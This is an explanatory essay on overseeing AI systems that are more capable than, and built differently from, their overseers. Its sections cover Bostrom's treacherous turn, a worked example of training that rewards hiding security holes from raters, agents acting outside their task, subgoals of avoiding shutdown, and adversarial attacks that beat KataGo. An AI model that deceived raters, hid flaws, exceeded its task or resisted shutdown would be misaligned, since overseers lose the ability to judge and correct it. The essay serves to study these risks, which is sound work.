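# Understanding and overseeing minds that are smarter than humans and built differently

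## The problem of judging a mind that is smarter and built differently

One problem in AI safety is how people can predict, understand, judge and correct an AI system that reasons better than they do and whose thinking did not come from human biology or upbringing. This problem is part of alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue what their makers and users intend and to act well where nobody gave instructions. Oversight means judging and correcting such a system, and the overseer is the person or weaker AI system that does it. The capability gap is how much better the system is than its overseer at a given task.

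A system can be hard to oversee because it is more capable than the overseer or because it works differently from the overseer. Either difficulty can occur without the other, though discussions of AI usually conflate them.

A brilliant mathematician is smarter than most of the people who employ her, but her mind is built like theirs. Her employers could not have found her proofs and may not be able to follow them. They can still guess a great deal about her because, like them, she gets tired, wants recognition, dislikes looking foolish, and uses words in much the same way. They can also ask other mathematicians about her proofs.

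An octopus is built differently from a human but is not smarter. Its lineage split from the human one more than 500 million years ago, and most of its neurons are in its arms. A keeper may have little idea what the octopus experiences, if anything. But the keeper can run an experiment, repeat it with one thing changed, and trust the result, because the octopus cannot work out what the experiment is for and adjust its behavior in response.

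A chess engine is smarter than humans at chess and built differently. World champions cannot predict which move the program Stockfish will choose. *The Problem*, an essay by MIRI, a research institute that expects smarter-than-human AI to end in catastrophe if it comes soon, uses Stockfish as an example of relentless pursuit of a goal because the program changes its plans at once when an opponent obstructs them and never goes easy on anyone. Stockfish is still simple to oversee because the rules define winning exactly, anyone can see the result on the board, and its moves have no effect outside the game.

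A broadly superhuman AI would be both smarter than humans in every field and built differently from them. Overseers can judge a game by looking at the board, but they would need years, at least, to find out whether an economic policy or a new drug was a good one, and the system's actions would affect the world they live in. Their knowledge of human nature would help them less than it helps the mathematician's employers. Unlike the octopus, the system might well know what their experiments were for.

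### From Turing to Bostrom

*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, Turing thought that humanity should "feel greatly humbled".

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under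 control".

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that Good had stopped short of the disturbing part, which is that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge also distinguished faster minds from better ones. A "weakly superhuman" mind is human-like but runs faster. Vinge thought even this mind would be hard to contain, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its captors would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. "Strong" superhumanity would be a difference in kind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of the dog's time, would arrive at any human insight. The distinction matters for oversight because people can sometimes catch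 up with a faster mind by taking longer or dividing the work, but if a mind differs in kind, extra time may not help them any more than it would help the dog.

By 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, attention had moved to what counts as evidence of safety. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, developers test an AI in a closed environment, see it behave better the smarter it gets, and let it out. Bostrom objects that an AI with quite different aims might behave just as well while it was weak. He calls the moment when it stops behaving well the "treacherous turn". The AI need not have planned this from the start. An AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy would at first give helpful answers and earn money. Its conduct would change only once it was capable enough to see that electrodes in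 the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. Good conduct at one level of capability is therefore weak evidence about conduct at a much higher one.

### How current models come about

Turing, Good, Vinge and Bostrom had no machine of this kind to examine. Good assumed that people would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought before they could design one. Engineers have since made a lot of progress without that understanding.

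Current AI models are neural networks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes them as layers of connected processing units, called neurons because brain cells loosely inspired them. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it and passes a number on. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has many billions of weights. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them a little whenever the network makes a mistake.

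The first stage is pre-training. Developers feed the network text from across the internet and have it predict each next word, or piece of a word. The usual measure of its error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the word that actually follows. The error is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The algorithm works out which way to change each weight to make the error smaller, and moves the weight slightly that way. Repeating this over a huge amount of text takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Predicting text well requires learning grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal about the people who wrote it, and the network acquires some of each.

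Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue text but is a poor assistant. Developers improve it with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores are based on people's ratings. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer instead. Developers also train models to write out a chain of thought, the text in which a model works towards an answer. They then connect the model to web browsers and other tools, making it an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human involvement.

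Researchers say that language models are grown more than they are designed. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts them with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. No programmer wrote the way a language model summarizes a financial document. Amodei likens training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where the grower sets the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University uses a tomato plant to make the same point in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). People plant the seed, water it and weed around it, he says, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the company's large training runs experiments whose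 results sometimes surprise the people running them.

MIRI, which wants governments to halt this work, and the companies doing it both describe AI systems as grown, and their agreement is good reason to accept that description. People may still be able to control a grown system. Amodei notes that people understand economies and snowflakes in principle but not in detail, and that they can sometimes control such systems. But a grown system has no blueprint in which an overseer could look up its aims, and it takes experiments to find out how closely its thinking resembles human thinking.

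By December 2026, training of this kind had made AI better than human experts in parts of mathematics, programming and computer security. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Pachocki describes them as becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems. In other areas their abilities are uneven, or "jagged". The same report describes systems that matched experts on graduate-level science questions but made up facts, did worse in languages with little text online and could not do housework when controlling a robot. Pachocki attributes this unevenness partly to current algorithms, which generally improve easily measured abilities faster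 than others.

### What oversight requires

An overseer has to predict the system, understand it, judge its work and correct it. Predicting means knowing roughly what the system will do early enough to prevent it. In a domain as complicated as chess, nobody can foresee a better player's exact moves, a limit known as Vinge's principle, so the overseer has to predict results instead. Understanding means finding out why the system acted as it did, what it knows and which concepts it uses. A common upbringing gives people much of this understanding of each other without their noticing. Judging means deciding whether a piece of work is good, including the parts the overseer could not have produced.

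MIRI argues that correcting an AI system, which means changing or stopping it when it goes wrong, will become harder than correcting ordinary software. People who want to change the system's goal or switch it off are obstacles to that goal, and a capable system finds ways around obstacles. The argument assumes an AI that pursues its goal as single-mindedly as the chess engine Stockfish pursues checkmate. MIRI expects AI to move in that direction as companies train it for longer tasks.

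A mind's greater capability mainly makes it harder for people to predict and judge, while its different build mainly makes it harder to understand. Both make it harder to correct, since people cannot correct an error they have not noticed.

When people can't judge a model's output correctly during training, their errors shape the model. *Superalignment*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives the example of a superhuman model that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. If the company asks a human rater whether the code contains a security backdoor, the rater has no way of knowing.

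Suppose a model's code sometimes has a security hole. In this invented example, the rater gives the work 7 out of 10 if the model points out the hole. If the model stays silent, the rater gives 10 when they miss the hole and 0 when they find it. A rater who finds holes with probability d therefore gives work with an undisclosed hole an average of 10 × (1 − d). For an expert who finds nine holes in ten, that average is 1, so training teaches the model to disclose holes. For a rater who finds one in ten, it is 9, so the same training teaches the model to stay silent. Silence gets the higher average rating whenever d is below 0.3. This can happen even if the model has no wish to deceive anyone and the rater is perfectly diligent, because training favors whatever gets higher ratings, including code that only looks safe.

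This argument rests on reasoning rather than an experiment, but what companies pay their raters supports it. According to Situational Awareness, pay rose within a few years from a few dollars an hour to about $100 an hour for the hardest questions. Better raters raise d for as long as there are people good enough to hire. Companies also use other graders. Pachocki says that an AI now usually scores a model's conduct against a written set of principles, and that this works well in the average case but depends on training having covered the right situations. In an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but still took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of their training. Automatic checks have a narrower weakness, which is that a program can pass every test of what it should do and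 still contain a backdoor that none of the tests check for.

### Ants who align humans

Even if an AI did exactly what its makers asked, they would still have a problem, because they could only ask in terms of their own concepts. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, points out that nobody can illustrate this problem directly, since no human can describe an option that humans could not have dreamed of. Conitzer therefore puts humans in the AI's place and ants in the makers' place. In this story, ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' wishes, and the humans write short memoirs of how it went.

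In the first memoir, the humans do what ants can ask for. They build bridges and spear anteaters, but they never develop a theory of infectious disease, so they do not know what to do when the colonies start to die. Humans who have more freedom and feel satisfaction at every anteater killed do worse. They breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, then drop them beside the colonies so they can spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand the concept of an anteater farm.

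Tighter rules on the humans bring the helplessness back. If the humans may study disease but may not change the work they do for the ants, they identify a deadly fungus and keep building bridges. If they may only give information, they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain the fungus. If they may take only actions that ants would recognize, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal drug.

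In two memoirs, humans use all their powers to protect the ants. In one, the Ant Hill is sacred and may not change, so humans fill other planets with laboratories while the ants stay on Earth, unaware that planets exist. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to establish what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has decided that some of them would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such an offer would no longer be the same creatures.

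The ants in the memoirs lose most of the humans' help if they limit the humans to what ants understand, but they can no longer check the humans' work if they allow more leeway. How far this applies to people and AI depends on the size of the gap between them. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will end up only a little beyond what a gifted person could reach after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions. Conitzer is skeptical of this possibility, partly because people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work on it. This is weak evidence, since physicists test and use quantum theory very successfully without that intuition, and people may likewise be able to check much of what an AI does without grasping it intuitively.

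### Whether "smarter" means anything

A common objection to ranking ants, humans and superhuman AI on a single scale is that intelligence consists of many abilities, which different minds have in different proportions. For example, a pocket calculator is better than any human at long division, and a chess engine cannot plan a dinner. If there is no single scale, "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning, and a problem stated in those terms may not have one either.

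Pachocki agrees that the intelligence training produces is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", but argues that the problem remains because an AI "just needs to surpass enough" human abilities to become very useful or very dangerous. Conitzer likewise finds it more realistic to fear an AI that is vastly superior in some respects, such as speed or engineering, and still inferior in others. The rater in the coding example can no longer judge the model's code reliably once it contains holes the rater cannot find, regardless of what else the model can do.

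The objection does mean that the gap has to be measured task by task. An overseer may be able to judge one part of a job but not the next. Pachocki adds that as AI passes people on more abilities, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable it is. Because AI's abilities are uneven, people remain the better judges in some fields. For the same reason, a model's failure at something easy doesn't show that the overseer can keep up with it at something hard.

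## Predicting an agent more capable than oneself

Vinge's principle is that people cannot predict exactly what an agent more capable than they are will do in a rich domain, meaning one too complicated for them to know the best move. The idea comes from fiction writing. When Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out everything such a character would do, an author would have to be as intelligent as the character.

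*Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia whose AI alignment articles are mostly by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies the argument to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move in any position could play at least as well by making the same moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not play that well, so to build it they had to give up knowing all its moves in advance.

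In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the argument into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction. An average chess player correctly guesses many of a champion's moves, for instance when only one move gets the king out of check. Yampolskiy also accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

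The principle does not apply to tic-tac-toe, because people can learn to play it perfectly. Even a perfect program can only draw against them. They may not know which of two equally good squares it will choose, but they could have found any good move it makes. This holds only while the program can do nothing except play. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. That program would be acting in the real world, a far richer domain than the game.

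The argument also depends on a real capability gap, though agents can be unpredictable without one. A program that is worse than people overall may still surprise them by searching among options they rarely consider, and Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about AI doing surprising things fit this description. *Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008) derives another source of unpredictability by modeling an observer who can distinguish only a fixed number of states. If the agent keeps going long enough without repeating itself, this observer will see what looks like the same state lead to different actions. A surprising action alone is therefore not evidence that an agent is smarter than its observer.

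### Predicting with a computer's help

Arbital's statement of the principle covers only prediction "without machine aid". A reader objects on the same page that a person could find Deep Blue's next move by doing its calculations with pencil and paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second. A person working through one position a second would need more than 500 years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

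The time hierarchy theorem implies that some programs that take n² steps cannot be simulated in significantly fewer, so there is no general shortcut for simulating a program. But as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), this does not stop one agent from predicting another, because the predictor needs only a bit more computing power than the agent it predicts.

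A company can run a copy of its own model first to see what it does. This helps if the company can reproduce the situation exactly, including any random choices the model makes. It usually can't do that for an agent that will spend a week dealing with customers and websites. Knowing what the model will do is also not enough to judge whether the action is good. For example, someone who learns Deep Blue's next move in advance may still have no idea why it is a good move.

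### Unsure of the move, sure of the result

People who cannot predict a capable agent's actions can often predict the result. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*. As an agent gets more capable, an observer becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome.

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a forecaster has no idea which it will choose. The forecaster can give each move a probability of 5%, and this forecast is calibrated because exactly one of the 20 moves, or 5% of them, will happen. The forecaster's uncertainty in bits is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum is over all of them. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For 20 moves at 5% each, the formula gives log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, slightly more than four coin tosses.

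The result is much less uncertain. Chess organizations give players Elo ratings, numbers calculated from past results. If a player's opponent has a rating d points higher, the player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect half the points. A player rated 400 points below the opponent expects about 9% of them, and one rated 800 points below expects 1/101, or about 1%. If there are no draws, the uncertainty about who wins an 800-point mismatch is only 0.08 bits, less than a fiftieth of the uncertainty about a single move.

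In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky uses a similar case to ask what it means to believe that someone is intelligent. An amateur watches Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. The amateur is too weak to tell the two apart by their moves, and would guess the same move for either in any position. Yet the belief that Kasparov is the better player has content, because it leads the amateur to expect Kasparov to win. The essay therefore ties a belief in someone's intelligence to expected results rather than to any particular action.

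### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Uncertainty about a capable agent differs from uncertainty about a random one. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. On each turn, a forecaster gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The forecaster has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

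For example, if one of 20 moves wins and the other 19 lose, a forecaster who can't tell which is which assigns each move a probability of 5%. Deep Blue will probably find the winning move, while RandomBlue has one chance in 20. If three such positions come up in a game, RandomBlue's chance of getting all of them right is one in 8,000.

A surprising move is therefore bad news for someone playing Deep Blue and good news for someone playing RandomBlue. Suppose the opponent expects Deep Blue to capture a rook, but it instead leaves its queen open to capture, a move they had given only a 1% chance. Deep Blue picks the move it rates highest, so it must have rated this one above capturing the rook. Capturing the rook may be worse than it looked. But since the opponent thought the queen move so unlikely, that move is probably also much better than they realized, and they should expect the rest of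 the game to go worse for them. If RandomBlue leaves its queen there, it has merely drawn a bad move, and the opponent can take the queen.

Professional players of Go, in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and each other's stones, reason this way about programs. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, started with a two-stone advantage and beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, two games to one. People can no longer compete with such programs on even terms, so the organizers chose a handicap meant to make the chances about equal (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. In the first game, KataGo surprised Shin with an early move and won decisively (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026).

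Shin won the second game by trying to protect his early lead. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, explains why strong players avoid fighting AI. When a program starts a fight or leaves a vulnerable group of stones alone, its opponent can be almost certain that the program has an answer ready. The article implies that a weaker player who left the group alone might just be making a mistake.

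The contrast between Deep Blue and RandomBlue depends on the forecaster's limited computing power. By the rules of probability, forecasts for every move in every position can be combined into a forecast for the whole game. The move forecasts are the same for both players, so the forecaster should expect Deep Blue to lose as often as RandomBlue. The forecaster believes otherwise because they cannot work through all the possible games. They know that Deep Blue plays well, but their probabilities for its moves do not include this knowledge.

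A logically omniscient forecaster, one who knows every logical consequence of what they know, would not have this mismatch. They would work out Deep Blue's move from its program and give that move a probability of 100%. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), observe that such a forecaster cannot know that an agent will act rationally without knowing which actions it will take. People and computers often know only that an agent will act rationally, and an AI that builds a more capable successor would be in the same position.

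A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) compares predicting a more capable agent to betting against someone better informed, and suggests that the only way to avoid losing money is to refuse some bets. Someone who gives each of Deep Blue's moves a 5% chance should not offer Deep Blue's programmers odds of 19 to 1 on the next one.

### Strategies that people would not recognize

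An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. Deep Blue is uncontainable in this sense, but its strategies use only the rules of chess. Its opponents know those rules, so they can play out a surprising line afterwards and see that it wins.

In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, the agent also knows facts that people don't, and uses them to make plans that people would not recognize as good even if they saw them in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over the surfaces inside. But if they were shown a sketch of an air conditioner, they would not see why it would cool anything. The machine heats a gas by compressing it, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand and cool. To understand this, they would need to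 know how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. Reading an AI's plan before approving it gives little protection if the plan depends on facts the reader doesn't know.

Yampolskiy reports arguments for and against the view that future AI will be strongly uncontainable. One argument for it is that some fields, such as human psychology, are complicated and only partly understood, and past discoveries about how to influence people have often been surprising. Another is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, even though they had the same kind of brain, and the present generation is very unlikely to be the first to know everything relevant.

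People understand some fields well enough to predict what even a more capable agent cannot do. Chemists can be confident that no AI, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms but leave the nuclei unchanged, and the nucleus determines whether an atom is lead or gold. More speculatively, the absence of alien civilizations on Earth is weak evidence that even a superintelligence could not travel faster than light, because their absence would be harder to explain if such travel were possible.

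The chemistry example is convincing, but it rules out only one method. Physicists can make tiny amounts of gold from lead in particle accelerators, and an AI that wanted gold could simply buy some. Knowing the laws of a field also does not mean knowing what a better thinker could do within them. Chess players know every rule of chess and still cannot predict Deep Blue's moves. Well-understood laws do help people check a plan once somebody explains it, and a plan that relies only on chemistry is easier to check than one that relies on human psychology.

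### What remains predictable

Deep Blue's programmers had written the rule it used to compare moves, so besides the result of a game, they could predict that it would steer towards positions the rule scored highly. Observers who have not seen an agent's design can sometimes infer its goal from its past actions. If those actions have all led to similar results, the agent may well be pursuing those results and may bring about more of them.

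Some predictions about an agent don't require knowing its goal. In an Arbital thought experiment, people find a huge alien machine. If it contained metal pipes, they could guess that its makers wanted something that would keep its shape. If it contained superconducting cables, which carry electricity without loss, they could guess that the cables were moving energy efficiently from one place to another. Without knowing what the machine was for, they might still conclude that its designers were highly intelligent.

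Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals share some useful subgoals. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to make money can both use energy, computing power and funds, and both will usually get further if nobody switches them off. People may therefore be surer of an agent's subgoals than of its final goal. These forecasts are vague, though. Someone can predict that an agent will want more computing power without knowing whether it will ask for it, buy it or steal it. An agent with a small task and little time may not try to get more.

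Yampolskiy goes much further and suggests that all such subgoals reduce to a drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. But a program whose only goal is to win the games it plays would gain nothing from more intelligence if it already won all of them.

Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen objected to Vinge's claim that people cannot predict what happens after superhuman AI arrives. In comments that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom predicts that superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that economics would partly explain how competing superintelligences behave. He also proposes predicting the future from the values of the people who build the first superintelligence, though this works only if they succeed in giving it those values. Nielsen says in the same exchange that people can at least rule out futures that would break the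 laws of physics.

Physics also has systems whose broad behavior is predictable even though their details are not. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these grids, the only way to find the exact future state is to run every step. Yampolskiy describes how Israeli and Goldenfeld nevertheless found simpler rules that predict some such grids at a larger scale, without the small details. Their result does not show that AI systems also have simple large-scale rules.

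### Knowing the goal

Forecasting what an agent will bring about usually requires knowing its goal and trusting that it is competent to achieve it. Suppose a forecaster would be 99% sure of a result if they were certain of both. If they are instead 90% sure of the goal and 95% sure of the agent's competence, and treat the two as independent, the probability that the result comes about this way is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 85%. If they are wrong about the goal, greater capability makes the agent better at producing a result they did not expect.

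Deep Blue's programmers could read its goal in its code. Developers of modern AI have no code that states its goals, and they are unsure what goals training produces.

Inferring the goal from behavior is also unreliable. An AI that has traded profitably for a company for years may be trying to make the company richer, or to make the number in the company's account as large as possible. These aims lead to the same trades until the AI gets a chance to edit the number directly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows mathematically that even a complete record of behavior may not settle such questions, because agents with different internal models of the world can produce the same record and then choose differently in a new setting. An observer can rule out a choice only if every model that fits the record ranks some other choice above it.

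### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a weak player

Go is a good place to test the assumption of competence because the goal is not in doubt. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, which learned Go by playing itself. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, each roughly one position that KataGo considers.

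The attacking program started with no knowledge of Go and played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. This let a weak player predict a much stronger one well enough to exploit it.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

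Repeating the training against the protected version produced a different attack. The new "cyclic" attacker encourages KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unprotected version at 4,096 visits a move, which is enough search to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

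The attacker is not good at Go, and amateurs beat it. A single Elo rating for each player cannot describe these results. A score of 97.3% against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 points above it, but the attacker's losses to amateurs would put it far below. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help.

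David Wu, who developed KataGo, explains the blind spot in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an account of later experiments by the research organization FAR.AI. Such rings rarely appear when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little practice with them, and what it learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough. The rings also vary widely in size, in the group inside and in the stones around them, and Wu suggests that any one attacker finds only one or two of KataGo's weaknesses among them.

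*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developers had already begun using in December 2022, was to start a small share of its practice games from ring positions. This stopped the original attacker almost completely, but attackers trained further beat the improved program. The second was to train KataGo and its attackers against each other for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. If the old network type had caused the blind spot, this change should have removed it.

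The table shows how often cyclic attackers won, including results from *Beyond the Board*.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same | 1 million | 82% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
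| The same | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
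| The same | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it was not a practical defense. At ten million visits per move, KataGo takes more than an hour to choose each move even on high-end consumer hardware, and the attacker still won most of its 50 games at that setting.

The researchers also found a new weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. Wu's best guess is that the rule matters so rarely that KataGo's network had not learned to recognize when it does.

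The defenses still helped. Training against a known attack took little computing power and worked well against that attack, and finding a new one usually took more computing power than attacking the undefended KataGo. After nine rounds of training, KataGo nearly always beat the new attacker when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. But the attackers took much less computing power to train than the programs they beat, less than 5% as much in the new attacker's case.

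In a July 2024 Nature article, reprinted in Scientific American as *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Adam Gleave, who worked on both sets of experiments, said the team had begun to call such programs "typically superhuman". Wu describes them as superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. The forecast that KataGo will win is still excellent for a game against an ordinary opponent, but it fails against one who deliberately steers the game into positions that KataGo's training rarely covered.

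Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. An attacker that can practice against a fixed copy of its opponent also has a large advantage. But Go has exact rules, few options on each turn and a clear winner, which should make a program's weaknesses easier to find and fix than in most real work. Players had used KataGo as an opponent and a teacher since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the passing trick or the ring before the team trained a program to look for weaknesses.

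## How far AI systems think unlike humans

KataGo learned Go by playing itself and developed a blind spot that human amateurs do not have. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. An overseer who wants to understand these models by analogy with people needs to know how much learning from that writing makes them think like people.

Minds with different origins can still think alike. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina because there are few good ways to form an image. Two minds that face the same problem may likewise find the same solution, and separately trained networks often develop similar concepts. Origins matter more when a problem has several good solutions, or when only one of the minds has faced it.

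### How a language model's origins differ

In pre-training, a network's error falls when it predicts the next word correctly, whether or not the text is true. A teacher corrects a child who repeats a common mistake, but a network's error falls when it correctly predicts the same mistake on a web forum. The network also processes more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, but without the physical experience a child gets from dropping a cup or learning to walk.

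AI hardware also differs from the brain. MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. Human brains could not grow so easily, because bigger heads would have needed a wider birth canal, which would have made it harder to walk upright. The gap in speed of thought is smaller than the gap in switching speed, though, because a large model needs billions of operations for every word.

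A company can run thousands of copies of one model, but agreement between copies is weaker evidence than agreement between human experts. Experts learned separately and tend to make different mistakes, whereas copies have the same weights, so an argument that misleads one will probably mislead the others. Most models' weights also stay fixed while people use them, so a model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless it has access to saved notes.

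Finally, a language model has no body, so it lacks the hunger, pain and fatigue that shape what people want and how long they pursue it. If a model resists being switched off, the cause must be something else, such as the stories it learned from or a task it cannot finish once it is off.

### The space of possible minds

*The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (Sloman, 1984) argued against drawing a single line between things that have minds and things that do not. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," Sloman wrote (quoted in Ball, *The Book of Minds*, 2022). Sloman proposed comparing the abilities of people, animals and machines and the designs that produce them. In a 2018 talk, *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan took up the phrase and included extraterrestrial minds and kinds that could have evolved but never did.

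In an essay reprinted on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky draws the space of possible minds as a map. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a species that reproduces sexually cannot differ much. A region of smarter minds that would still be recognizable as people surrounds the dot, and a larger region around that contains whatever those minds might grow into. The rest of the map is for every other possible mind, and Yudkowsky writes that having a word for AI is "like having a word for everything that isn't ...".

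*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats all minds as software and concludes that there are infinitely many. This is easy to accept, since adding one memorized fact to a program makes a slightly different program, but it does not show how different the minds people actually build will be. Yudkowsky's map has the same limit, because developers do not pick points on it at random. They train networks on human text and keep the ones that people find useful, which could repeatedly lead them to one small region, either near the human dot or far from it.

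The map is more useful as a warning against anthropomorphism, the habit of filling gaps in one's knowledge of a mind with human traits. The habit works well among people. Someone can predict how a neighbor will take bad news by imagining receiving it themselves, because their brains are much alike. The same method might suggest that an AI will get bored with dull work or feel grateful to the people who made it. Assuming that a machine must be cold and logical is no safer, since that idea comes from human stories about machines.

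### Adding on a clock face

Researchers can sometimes check such guesses by working out how a network solves a problem. An early success was *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studied addition on a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. Numbers wrap around on a clock face, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. On the 113-position clock, 100 + 20 is 7.

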